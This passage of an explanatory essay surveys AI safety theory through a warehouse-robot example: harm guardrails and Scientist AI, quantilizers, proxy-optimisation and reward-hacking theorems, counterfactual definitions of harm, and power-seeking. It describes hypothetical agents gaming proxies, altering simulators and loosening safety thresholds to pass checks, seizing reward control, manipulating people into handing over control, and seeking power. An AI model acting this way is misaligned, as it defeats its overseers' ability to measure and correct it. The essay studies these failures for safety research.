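H must also stand for the right thing. Developers need a process that produces data about harm, though they don't have to write down a definition. Bengio and colleagues leave that process to future work. Suppose the data come from the warehouse's accident book. "H means an injury" and "H means an entry in the accident book" predict the same data while the book is accurate, so more data will not favour the first. If the book misses an injury, the evidence favours the second. If α is small enough, the guardrail keeps both hypotheses and can then refuse the first action that would tamper with the book, provided that the correct hypothesis counts tampering as harm.

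### What became of the bound in Scientist AI

The guardrail is now part of a larger programme. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals, which the nonprofit LawZero is developing. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out a formal safety case. The predictor takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. Its training data separate facts from claims, so "Anna said the aisle is clear" is evidence of what Anna said but doesn't prove that the aisle is clear. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers.

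Designers specify a harmful event H, and the guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H too much compared with giving no answer. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that the steps would work, but a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. For small risks, the limit mostly restricts the proportional increase in risk. With a limit of 0.5, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, a log-odds increase of 0.69, but release one that raises it from 10 to 15 per cent, an increase of 0.46.

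The 2026 guardrail uses the predictor's own probability, which averages over hypotheses, instead of searching for a cautious hypothesis as the earlier guardrail did. It allows for error by setting the limit conservatively. In the aisle example, the average was 0.5 per cent, so an absolute limit of 1 per cent would have let the robot through. Averaging makes paralysis less likely, but it removes the earlier protection when the true hypothesis has little weight.

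The new theorem shows that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor, meaning one that conceals harm, is at most C · R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training error before training starts, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Nobody can compute either number directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because no training signal points towards those errors.

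Caution doesn't help with a hazard that the data never reveal. The theorem measures danger by the ideal Bayesian posterior, which is the best set of beliefs given the prior and the data. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether that posterior recognises the relevant hazards, so the guardrail could miss the loose shelf too. They also assume that many small permitted risks don't add up to an unacceptable one over a whole deployment. Designers must still choose H. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve alignment by itself, but they think H can be imperfect here because only the guardrail and the analysis use it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the safety case does not cover misuse, one-off honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor.

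Scientist AI makes H easier to express. The predictor has a variable for every valid statement in ordinary language, so designers can write "a shelf falls on a worker" instead of searching for that event among 512 numbers. This works only if the predictor interprets such statements as people mean them, which Bengio and colleagues assume for the kinds of statement that matter. That is much closer to assuming a full translation than to assuming that a few variables have been located. Bengio (2025) acknowledges in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the predictor may also leave out some of what it has learned.

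### Choosing at random among good plans

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer does not require a variable for harm or any hypotheses about harm. It starts from a base distribution γ that gives each plan a probability, such as the probability that a human worker would choose it. With q = 0.01, it ranks the plans by its objective, takes the best ones that together make up 1 per cent of the base probability, and picks one of them at random, with probability proportional to γ.

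This can't multiply the probability of any plan by more than 1/q. If P(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks plan a, then for any cost c that is never negative,

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The procedure never uses c, so nobody has to know what c measures. Suppose a worker's usual choices carry a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. The quantilizer's chance is then at most 100 times that, or one in 10,000, even if every deadly plan is in the top 1 per cent. An agent that always took the best-scoring plan might pick a deadly one every time. The same factor of 100 applies to spoiled vaccines, blocked exits and harms that nobody has thought of.

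According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, no other strategy that meets this limit for every cost scores better on the objective. The limit also applies when an agent could defeat attainable utility preservation by building a second, unrestrained agent. If people almost never do that, a quantilizer rarely will either. A simple quantilizer draws 100 plans from the base distribution and carries out the best. It can only carry out a plan it has drawn, so the probability that it carries out any given plan is at most 100 times that plan's probability in the base distribution.

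The guarantee weakens when the agent makes many choices separately. Suppose the robot places 20 pallets, each in one of two positions, and exactly one of the 1,048,576 possible arrangements blocks every exit. Workers who choose positions at random produce that arrangement about once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 that treats each pallet as a separate choice always takes the higher-scoring position. If those positions make up the blocking arrangement, the robot blocks the exits every time, even though it at most doubles the probability of any one position. Choosing a whole arrangement at once with q = 0.01 would limit the chance to about one in 10,000. Separate choices are safe if the harms add up across pallets, but designers can't know this about a harm they haven't identified.

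The base distribution also has to be safe. If ordinary workers injure someone on 2 per cent of shifts, the limit for q = 0.01 is 200 per cent, which rules nothing out. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A base risk of one in a million is too small to measure in most warehouses, so people would have to assume it.

Learning the base distribution from people creates another risk. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study a method closely related to quantilization that penalizes an agent for departing from a learned imitation of trusted people. In an unprecedented situation, a Bayesian imitator can't rule out that those people would do something simple and extreme, such as seizing control of the reward. If it gives that behaviour a probability of one in 1,000, a quantilizer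 with q = 0.01 could choose it 10 per cent of the time, even if the people never would. More training data reduces this risk extremely slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. In an experiment with the language model Mixtral, an agent exploited the imitator's failure to rule out simple behaviour, with results that Cohen and colleagues call bad but not catastrophic.

The pessimistic agent is careful because past observations can't rule out a world where reward vanishes after a new event. The same limit makes the imitator permissive, since the observations also can't rule out a person who behaves wildly after a new event. Cohen and colleagues suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but its exact form is intractable and they could not test it.

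### The price of caution

A quantilizer loses little when good plans are common, but much more when the best plans are rare. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 scores 99.5 on average. If workers would find a far better warehouse layout only once in 100,000 attempts, the same quantilizer finds it with a probability of at most one in 1,000, because it can be at most 100 times as likely as the workers to choose any plan, whether brilliant or disastrous. According to a later theorem, limiting optimisation restores value lost through omitted variables, which gives designers another reason to accept this loss.

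The pessimistic agent needs a mentor to introduce each new kind of event, good or bad. It asks for help less often over time, so it may keep to familiar methods long after better ones exist. It can still learn to choose better among familiar options. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, heads gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to choose heads more often than the mentor does.

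The harm guardrail can permit an untried plan if every hypothesis it keeps predicts little harm. However, it refuses safe actions when the hypotheses disagree, and it must search for a cautious hypothesis before each action, which may take a lot of computation. It can distinguish promising new plans from dangerous ones only because H defines which outcomes count as harm. If H covers only injuries, the guardrail will let the robot leave the vaccines in the sun. The quantilizer and the pessimistic agent give the vaccines some protection even if nobody mentions them, but they also restrict harmless new plans.

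## The view that omitted variables undo the guarantee

Critics expect a planner to take resources away from the unprotected vaccines, while people who favour short lists see the omission as a gap that someone can fix later. Looking after vaccines takes time, space and electricity. If the planner's score doesn't count the vaccines, it can raise that score by spending those resources on something else, and a better planner will find more of them to take.

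The argument goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), which argues that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. Even an AI that wanted everything people want except variety might find the best possible experience and repeat it for ever. Researchers now call this claim value fragility.

This view is closely related to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives the example of a university department that maximises its publication count. Research improves at first, but then the staff start sending journals many variations of the same paper.

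Yudkowsky's thesis gives no way to work out how much worse an omission makes the outcome, or how hard an AI has to optimise before the omission matters. Later theorems address these questions, but their assumptions need as much attention as their conclusions.

### Spending what nobody counts

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world by L attributes, and people's utility U increases with each one. A cost function C also increases with each attribute, and a state is feasible only if C is at most zero, so the attributes compete for shared resources. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot receives a proxy for U that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot changes the world gradually and, in the long run, raises the proxy as high as possible.

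Suppose the warehouse robot has three hours a day to divide between moving pallets (a), keeping the aisles safe (b) and looking after the cold store (c), so a + b + c = 3. People's utility is U = ln a + ln b + ln c, so an extra minute on a job matters less the more time the job already gets. Nobody thought of the cold store, so the proxy is ln a + ln b. The robot starts with half an hour on pallets, half an hour on the aisles and two hours on the cold store.

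| Hours on cold store | Hours on each named job | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | −1.39 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 1.37 | 0.62 | −0.69 |
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 0.74 | −1.56 |
| 0.001 | 1.4995 | 0.81 | −6.10 |

At first the proxy works well, because two hours was too long to spend on the cold store. An hour on each job is the best possible division, but the proxy keeps rising beyond that point, so the robot keeps taking time from the cold store. When the cold store gets 16 minutes, true utility is back to its starting level. Taking away the last six minutes adds less than 0.07 to the proxy, while true utility falls without limit.

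Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a named attribute, and score higher, so the process would not have converged.

Ending at a floor need not be terrible, so they also ask when the loss is unbounded. Their condition is that for every level of utility u, however bad, the set of feasible states at least as good as u is compact. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. If the condition holds, then for every incomplete proxy, utility eventually falls below any given level, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If it fails, some incomplete proxy can rise as far as possible while utility keeps returning to an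 acceptable level. When the condition holds, the reason is typically diminishing returns. It holds in the robot example if the attributes are the logarithms of the hours, which can be any real numbers.

Their example is a website whose owners value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the site starts with 7 points each for diversity and well-being and 1 each for revenue and engagement, for a utility of 16. The best state has 5 points for each, for a utility of 20. If no value can fall below zero, an algorithm that maximises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 points for each of them and none for diversity or well-being, for a utility of 14.1.

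### How far an omitted variable can fall

Real losses are usually limited, since the same vaccines can't be ruined twice. If a timer guarantees the cold store half an hour a day, the robot ends with a utility of −0.25, better than where it started. Neth objects that the compactness condition therefore doesn't establish that a proxy does harm in any actual case. In an example with happiness and beauty, maximising happiness alone lowers their total from 6 to 4.25 if both start at 3, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if both start at 2.

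Neth also thinks the condition is too strict, because it excludes every utility function that has a worst possible level. People can surely suffer from a bad proxy even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, requires some omitted attribute to be above its floor now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor to be worse than the present. If the condition holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are today. The condition needs only a ranking of states, not a numerical utility. In the robot example, it holds exactly when the cold store's floor is below 16 minutes.

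A more useful test for anyone drawing up a list of safety predicates is to ask, for each variable they leave out, whether any amount of the listed things would make up for losing it entirely. The warehouse owners might accept a ruined shipment of vaccines in exchange for enough extra deliveries, but nobody would accept unbreathable air. The test also has to be applied to all the omitted variables together, because the robot pushes all of them to their lowest values, and losses that are tolerable individually may be intolerable together.

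Both versions describe only where optimisation ends, not how fast the decline is, so optimising a proxy might do good for years before it does harm.

### Holding everything else still

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that naming a few attributes can be enough. If the robot keeps every unnamed attribute exactly as it was, and its proxy is the true utility function with those attributes fixed at their present values, then every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility, however few attributes the designers name.

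However, the robot may then have little left to do. If the cold store keeps its two hours, the other jobs share one hour, which the robot already divides in the best way. It could have helped only if it had started with a worse division. For example, starting with 12 minutes on pallets and 48 on the aisles, it could have raised utility from −1.14 to −0.69.

To do better, people have to keep changing which attributes the proxy names. In each round they name the attribute that would benefit most from extra resources and the one that would benefit least, and the robot keeps the others fixed. In the first round it could rebalance resources between pallets and the cold store, which raises utility from −0.69 to −0.25. Rebalancing between the aisles and pallets next raises it to −0.04, and further rounds approach the best division. Neth points out that this requires people to eventually measure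 every attribute and how much it matters. If they could do that, they would have little need for a proxy.

The robot must also keep variables unchanged that nobody has identified, which impact penalties try to achieve. The theorem assumes that the robot fully succeeds at this, so it supports the aim of those penalties but doesn't show that any of them achieves it.

If holding everything still is too difficult, people can instead watch and intervene. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that small changes are safe if the proxy names the attributes that matter most at the moment and the robot takes no more from the others than it uses. At the start of the robot example, an extra minute on pallets or the aisles is worth four times as much as one on the cold store, so those two jobs are the right ones to name. That stops being true when each job gets an hour, and somebody has to step in then. A wasteful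 robot might wreck the cold store for a tiny gain elsewhere, so the only safe response to the worst such robot is to switch it off at once.

Neth suggests a less demanding rule, which is to stop as soon as things start getting worse, so people need to know only the direction of change. Even that can be hard to judge, because damage may appear late or have another cause. Spoiled vaccines, for example, look the same as good ones until someone tests them. So these results also support protecting human control, but only where people can notice that they are losing something they forgot to name.

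### Naming everything with the wrong weights

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that leave attributes out. Neth acknowledges this limitation, since a proxy might instead include every attribute but weigh them wrongly, or measure something else that only correlates with what people value. Neth still thinks omission is worth studying because people often cannot measure everything that matters.

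Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study wrong weights. Their trade-off proxies rise with every attribute that people care about, but may exchange one for another at the wrong rate. They call a proxy η-catastrophic if expected human utility ends up at or below η as the agent's optimising power grows without limit, whatever optimisation method the agent uses and whatever probabilities it starts from.

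When the feasible combinations of attributes are bounded, an η-catastrophic trade-off proxy exists if and only if some point on the Pareto frontier has a true utility of η or less. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible combinations in which no attribute can rise without another falling.

In the robot example, suppose every job gets at least six minutes. Any division that uses all three hours is then on the frontier. The worst gives 2.8 hours to one job and six minutes to each of the others, for a utility of −3.58. Optimizing a proxy that gives pallets 30 times the weight of each other job produces this division. The result is much worse than leaving out the cold store and weighting the other two jobs correctly, which gives −1.56. A smaller error does less damage: giving pallets twice their correct weight gives −0.17.

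Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, but may still buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. For a proxy to lead to the worst feasible state, though, the feasible region must include a combination that, compared with any other, is neither at least as good in every attribute nor at least as bad in every attribute. They consider such a region possible but not very natural.

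They note that their proof shows that bad proxies exist, but not how likely they are. Estimating the likelihood would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training produces. Training seems to favour simple functions, but how simple a function looks depends on the language used to describe it. The same caveat applies to their other results, about proxies that agree with human values almost everywhere. In a railway example with four switch settings, a proxy gives three the right value but rates the fourth, a crash, as the best. An agent that searches for the highest-rated setting would choose the crash, but the theorem doesn't show how often training would produce such a proxy.

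The frontier theorem also suggests a remedy that fits safety predicates well, which is to require the robot to spend at least half an hour on each job. The worst division on the frontier then gives two hours to one job and half an hour to each of the others. Its utility is −0.69, the same as at the start, so no choice of weights can leave people worse off. Rough minimums can therefore replace an exact set of weights, but only if all three jobs have one.

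*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter standard. It calls a proxy hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite order. Suppose a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the robot can only choose which rooms to clean, a proxy that leaves out just the kitchen is unhackable, because a clean kitchen is never worth more than a clean room that the proxy counts. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

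If the robot may also act at random, the better proxy fails too. It ranks cleaning the attic one day in ten above cleaning the kitchen every day. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every random policy is available, a proxy that gives any useful information is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if the true reward ranks them all equally. But for any finite set of policies, at least one pair of a true reward and a useful proxy is unhackable. Since a single trivial disagreement makes a proxy hackable, we can learn very little from the result about how much damage to expect.

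### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much designers would have to tell an agent about human preferences to make its objective safe. Their theorem covers any objective that depends only on outcomes, so Neth's point about the kinds of proxy does not weaken it. The theorem does not cover objectives that depend directly on the agent's actions, such as Nayebi's reward for waiting.

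An outcome is a complete record of what happens, with a true reward between −1 and 1. The designers fix the objective in advance, then the agent learns how the world works and maximises it. For the result to reach a safety threshold V, the objective must contain at least

d(V, B) / p

bits of information about the true reward. The baseline B describes how well people fare if a capable agent maximises an objective that has nothing to do with their preferences. It is the average true reward in that case plus half the standard deviation. The attainability p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the ways the world might turn out to be, for whichever outcome makes this chance highest. The numerator is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two biased coins are:

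d(V, B) = V log₂(V/B) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − B)).

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the divergence is about 2.33 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits.

A simplified case explains the division by p. Suppose the possible outcomes fall at random into a million groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group that its objective ranks highest. The designers don't know which group it will be, so they need the objective to rank a good outcome highest in about half the groups, which takes a couple of bits on average for each of those groups.

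But 2.3 million bits is only about 0.3 megabytes, and developers already train reward models on far more data than that. If the training data of a large language model holds about 10¹⁵ bits, as the commenter on Nayebi's work suggested, the bound exceeds it only when attainability is below about 2 in 10¹⁵. So whether the theorem makes a safe objective impractical depends on p and B, and nobody has measured either for a real agent.

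Marklund and colleagues believe that realistic values would make the bound prohibitive. They describe an agent that maintains a power grid's software, where an outcome includes every future prompt, data feed and log. Specifying one acceptable outcome might take terabytes, and the designers might need to specify millions or billions, because any one of them would probably be unattainable. However, for the divergence to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. A baseline that small would require almost every detail of those logs to matter to people, which seems very unlikely.

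The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learned one shift went well would then learn nothing about an otherwise identical shift in which one pallet stood a centimetre further left. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and partly relax the assumption. Their second theorem groups outcomes into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching a cell. If an agent could reach the most attainable cell one time in ten, the bound in the example would fall from 2.3 million bits to 23 bits.

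They argue that this would rarely help, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is, so p is no larger for a cell than for a single outcome. This assumption is doubtful. Suppose one cell contains all the shifts in which nobody is hurt and the vaccines stay cold, whatever the weather. On a sunny day the robot cannot bring about any of the rainy shifts in that cell, but it can still reach the cell through a sunny one. So a cell may be attainable every day even if each exact shift in it is attainable on very few days.

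Marklund and colleagues' worry about the power grid doesn't depend on the size of the bound. If the objective counts outages and simulated tests, the agent can reduce outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and pass the tests by altering the simulator. The designers could forbid both once they had thought of them, but Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all such failures in advance.

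They also prove that limiting optimisation can bring value back, a result they call Goldilocks' law. The agent starts from a distribution P₀, which chooses evenly among the best plans available to someone who knows nothing about the world or people's wishes. It then picks the distribution P that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P‖P₀),

where λ is the optimisation pressure. For any positive number of bits, however small, there is some proxy using no more than that and some λ with which the agent does better than P₀. The only condition is that the plans in P₀ sometimes differ in their real value.

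Suppose P₀ covers a million plans. Half are worth 0 by both the proxy and the true reward, and all but one of the rest are worth 0.5 by both. The last plan scores 1 on the proxy but has a true reward of −1. Choosing at random gives an average true reward of 0.25. The average rises to 0.50 with λ at 10, then falls to 0.44 at 20 and −0.80 at 30. The theorem guarantees that a good setting exists for some proxy, but it doesn't provide a way to find the setting or predict how much the agent will gain. Quantilizers similarly limit optimisation, but their bound on harm holds even if no one knows the true reward.

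### Constraints and tasks that end

These theorems do not falsify a guarantee about injuries, but they do challenge the view that life will be acceptable as long as the listed variables are fine. davidad claims only that guarantees about a short list of variables can make human survival highly probable. Ruined vaccines do not refute that claim, but it would be false if the list omitted a variable that people need to stay alive.

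Defenders of short lists can also reply that the theorems concern objectives an agent maximises, whereas a safety predicate is a constraint it satisfies or violates. But constraints alone don't answer Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. If the robot must spend at least an hour on the aisles and maximises its time on pallets, it will still take as much time as it can from the cold store. Once the cold store is down to six minutes, utility is −1.66. Over-approximation doesn't prevent this either, because it protects only the variables in the predicate.

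The reply is much stronger if the task has an end. Suppose the robot only has to spend an hour on pallets and an hour on the aisles. It gains nothing from going further, so the theorem, which needs a proxy that always rises, no longer applies. A robot that takes only what it needs would leave the cold store its hour and arrive at the best possible division, but it would have no reason to avoid damaging the cold store as it worked. It must also stop once the task is finished, whereas a robot that maximises the probability of having finished can always spend a few more minutes checking. And some tasks with an end, such as protecting the world from other people's AI, could use up a great deal before they are done.

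The reply also works against the frontier theorem of Cross and colleagues, because their trade-off proxies always rise too. It works only partly against Skalse and colleagues, because constraints can make a proxy unhackable only if they remove the plans on which it disagrees with the true reward.

It fails against Marklund and colleagues' theorem because the theorem permits objectives with ties. An objective can give 1 to every outcome in which the pallets arrive and nobody is hurt, and 0 to everything else. Many plans will then score 1, and the agent in the theorem chooses among them by a fixed rule unrelated to human preferences. If most of those plans are bad in ways the objective omits, the chosen one probably will be too. Ending the task helps only if the agent also tends to choose ordinary plans among those that succeed.

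### Variables that rise and fall together

The things people value are often linked, so protecting some of them may protect others that nobody listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude the most helpful links by assuming that the robot can always lower one attribute and use the freed resources to raise another. Suppose the canteen's food is in the same cold store as the vaccines, and the designers have listed the food. The robot can't let the store warm up without losing points, so the vaccines stay cold too. But it could still carry the vaccines outside to make room for more food.

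A link therefore protects an omitted variable only if no available plan can break it. The 80-decibel limit on sound meets this test. A correlation in past records is much weaker evidence of such a link. In the warehouse's logs, clean floors may coincide with cold vaccines because the same careful supervisor looks after both, so a robot that learns to polish floors would not help keep the vaccines cold.

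*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a proxy's correlation with its target in reference data does not establish that maximising the proxy maximises the target. It recommends testing a proxy under the selection pressure it will face, and adds that not every proxy becomes harmful. Neth notes that the theorem about floors needs only a proxy that rises with its own features. The theorem therefore applies even if the proxy measures something other than what people value, which would explain why such correlations disappear under optimisation.

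Links between attributes help more against wrong weights. If pallets, safety and the cold store all improved together up to a single best state, that state would be the whole Pareto frontier, and every trade-off proxy would lead to it.

They help most against the bound of Marklund and colleagues, although there the link that matters is between the values of different outcomes. For example, someone who learns that blocking the north fire exit is bad doesn't need to be taught the same about the south exit. The more often human preferences generalise like this, the fewer bits are needed to specify an objective.

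## Are harm and resource acquisition each a single variable?

A short list of safety predicates may become long once its entries are defined. The entries people propose most often, "harm no one" and "don't acquire resources," take only a few words to write, but either could require a long list of its own because someone has to decide what counts as harm and what counts as a resource.

### Harm depends on what would have happened

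The warehouse robot's injury function f(z) takes a single state and returns 1 or 0. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that harm can't be computed from a single state, because it depends on how a person would have fared if the agent had acted differently.

Their example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. A gentle drug cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the others. A harsh drug cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent, who are allergic to it. With either drug, 80 patients in 100 survive. The 20 who die on the gentle drug would also have died without it. Of the 20 who die on the harsh drug, 10 would have recovered with no treatment, assuming the allergy is unrelated to how well people resist the disease. So the gentle drug harms nobody and the harsh drug harms 10 patients in 100, but counting survivors doesn't show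 this difference.

They define the harm done by an action a that led to outcome y as

h = Σ P(y* | a, y) · max(0, U(y*) − U(y)).

Here y* is an outcome that a default action might have produced, P is its probability given what actually happened, and U is the person's utility function. The maximum prevents a benefit to one patient from cancelling harm to another. An agent can then maximise U − λh, where λ is the extra weight on harm. In a dosing model for the antipsychotic aripiprazole, built from clinical trial data, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced harm by 90 per cent and benefit by only 2 per cent.

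The figure of 10 doesn't follow from the survival rates. If everyone with the allergy were too frail to survive the disease, the harsh drug would harm nobody. If they were all robust, it would harm 20 patients in 100. A trial would find the same survival rates in both cases. The trial also can't show that the gentle drug is harmless, because its results are compatible with harm to as many as 20 in 100. Richens and colleagues suggest using this upper limit when the causal model is unknown. That is safe, but the limit is 20 for both drugs, so it can't distinguish between them.

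A typical world model learns the probability of each next state given the present state and an action, which is also what a trial measures. Two models can assign the same probabilities and still give different answers about harm. Engineers could run a simulation twice with the same random numbers, once for each action, and compare the results. But records of what happened give no reason to think that the simulator matches the two runs correctly, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without a drug.

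Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, no score based only on the action, its context and its outcome can solve this problem. For any such score, some change in how outcomes arise will lead an agent that maximises it to cause needless harm, even if its designers retrain it. The theorem doesn't show how likely such a change is, but a safety predicate that depends only on what happened has the same limitation.

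### Choosing the baseline

The definition also needs a default action. The table gives the number of patients in 100 whom each option harms, depending on the comparison.

| Option | Against no drug | Against the gentle drug | Against the harsh drug | Against the best option for each patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 0 | 30 | 40 | 46 |
| Gentle drug | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Harsh drug | 10 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

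Withholding both drugs therefore harms either nobody or 30 patients in 100, depending on the default. Richens and colleagues would use zero for a passer-by with no duty to help and 30 for a doctor whose guidelines require the gentle drug, although the same patients die and only the duty differs. They give no general method for choosing the default.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) replaces the default action with a default utility. An action harms someone if their utility ends up below the default and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. The harm is strict if the alternative would not have led to a worse outcome.

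Whether an action strictly harms someone can depend on which options the modeler includes. Suppose a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its lane and steers into the safety fence, which injures its passenger, Bob. Hitting the other car would have injured him more. If the model contains only these two options, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, so the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If the model includes alerting him as a third option, and he is right, the car strictly harmed him.

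Whether an act counts as harm also depends on custom. Beckers and colleagues note that a customer who leaves no tip arguably harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. The two cases have the same causal structure and can have the same utilities.

The two groups disagree about whether to build on a full theory of causation. Richens and colleagues describe a drowning soldier whose officer doesn't attempt a rescue. One enemy sharpshooter shoots the soldier, and another would have shot him if the officer had tried. Under the rival definition, which holds the second sharpshooter's inaction fixed, a rescue would have worked, so the officer harmed the soldier. Richens and colleagues think the officer only failed to benefit him. They also criticise the companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), for comparing each outcome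 with the best available alternative. By that comparison, shown in the last column of the table, the two drugs are equally harmful.

Richens and colleagues' definition of harm requires a further judgement about which causal paths to count. If Alice steals a dollar from Bob and thereby stops Eve from stealing two from him, most people would say that Alice harmed Bob. If Alice shoots a captive to spare him death by torture, many would say that she did not harm him. Richens and colleagues show that the same causal model describes both cases, so someone has to decide whether the prevented harm counts.

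Both definitions therefore need two inputs, people's utility functions and a view of what people are entitled to expect. The causal definition is also intractable to check in general, because a checker may have to hold every possible set of variables fixed in turn. Beckers and colleagues expect to apply it to models with few variables, but there are about 10¹⁵⁴ such sets of the robot's 512 numbers.

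### What an injury variable misses

The warehouse owners could avoid most of these questions by measuring only physical injury, which a doctor can recognise without knowing anyone's wishes. But an injury variable misses several other kinds of harm, some of which matter for preventing catastrophe.

Manipulation matters most because an agent can persuade people to hand over control without injuring anyone. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) analyses an adviser that gains power over a person only through its messages.

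Loss of autonomy can be trivial or catastrophic. A robot that clears a path for one worker may block another worker's station. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures such a loss by how much less a bystander's actions reveal about future states than under a reference policy. One blocked station is only a bad outcome, but *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that human control can erode through many transfers that each look unremarkable.

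Harm can also build up slowly. If the robot's choice of routes keeps diesel forklifts idling near the packing tables, workers may develop lung disease in fifteen years, even though nobody is injured during any single shift. Small risks add up over many actions, as small errors in the model do, so limiting the risk of each action doesn't help much. Slow harm becomes a catastrophe only if it affects very many people and nobody can reverse it.

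Preventing harm by omission mostly matters for achieving good outcomes. A robot that drives past a worker having a heart attack has behaved badly, but it leaves the worker no worse off than if there had been no robot. The exception is when people depend on the agent, as with the AI that takes over the economy and then stops maintaining it. If harm is measured against a default of doing nothing, stopping causes no harm by definition. For stopping to count as harm, the default would have to be that the AI keeps working, and someone would have to notice when people's dependence made that the right default.

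### Power as average attainable value

Resource acquisition looks easier, because people's wishes don't seem to enter into it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power in state s as the average value it could attain across many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

R is a reward function, V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect from s onwards, γ is the discount factor, and E averages over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front puts the result on the scale of one step's reward.

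Suppose the reward for each state is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A switched-off robot stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one draw. A robot that can stay where it is, or move to one other bay and stay there, has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. If the robot can reach n bays, counting its current one, its power is n/(n + 1).

Their theorem is that most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Suppose the robot can end up in one of three states: switched off, in bay 1, or in bay 2. Its reward depends only on that final state. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to these states. Being switched off gets the highest reward in two of them, and one of the bays gets it in the other four. The general proof also swaps rewards between states. It pairs each reward function that favours the smaller set of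 options with one that favours the larger set, provided that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one.

The theorem covers optimal agents in finite worlds that they can fully observe. It counts every swap as equally likely, but designers choose rewards deliberately, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most goals.

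Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that even if power would help with most goals, it doesn't follow that agents will seek it, let alone to a catastrophic degree. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but valuing fairness and other people's welfare would keep Thorstad from robbing a bank even with no risk of being caught. This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast. It affects how badly people need a predicate against power, but not whether they can define one.

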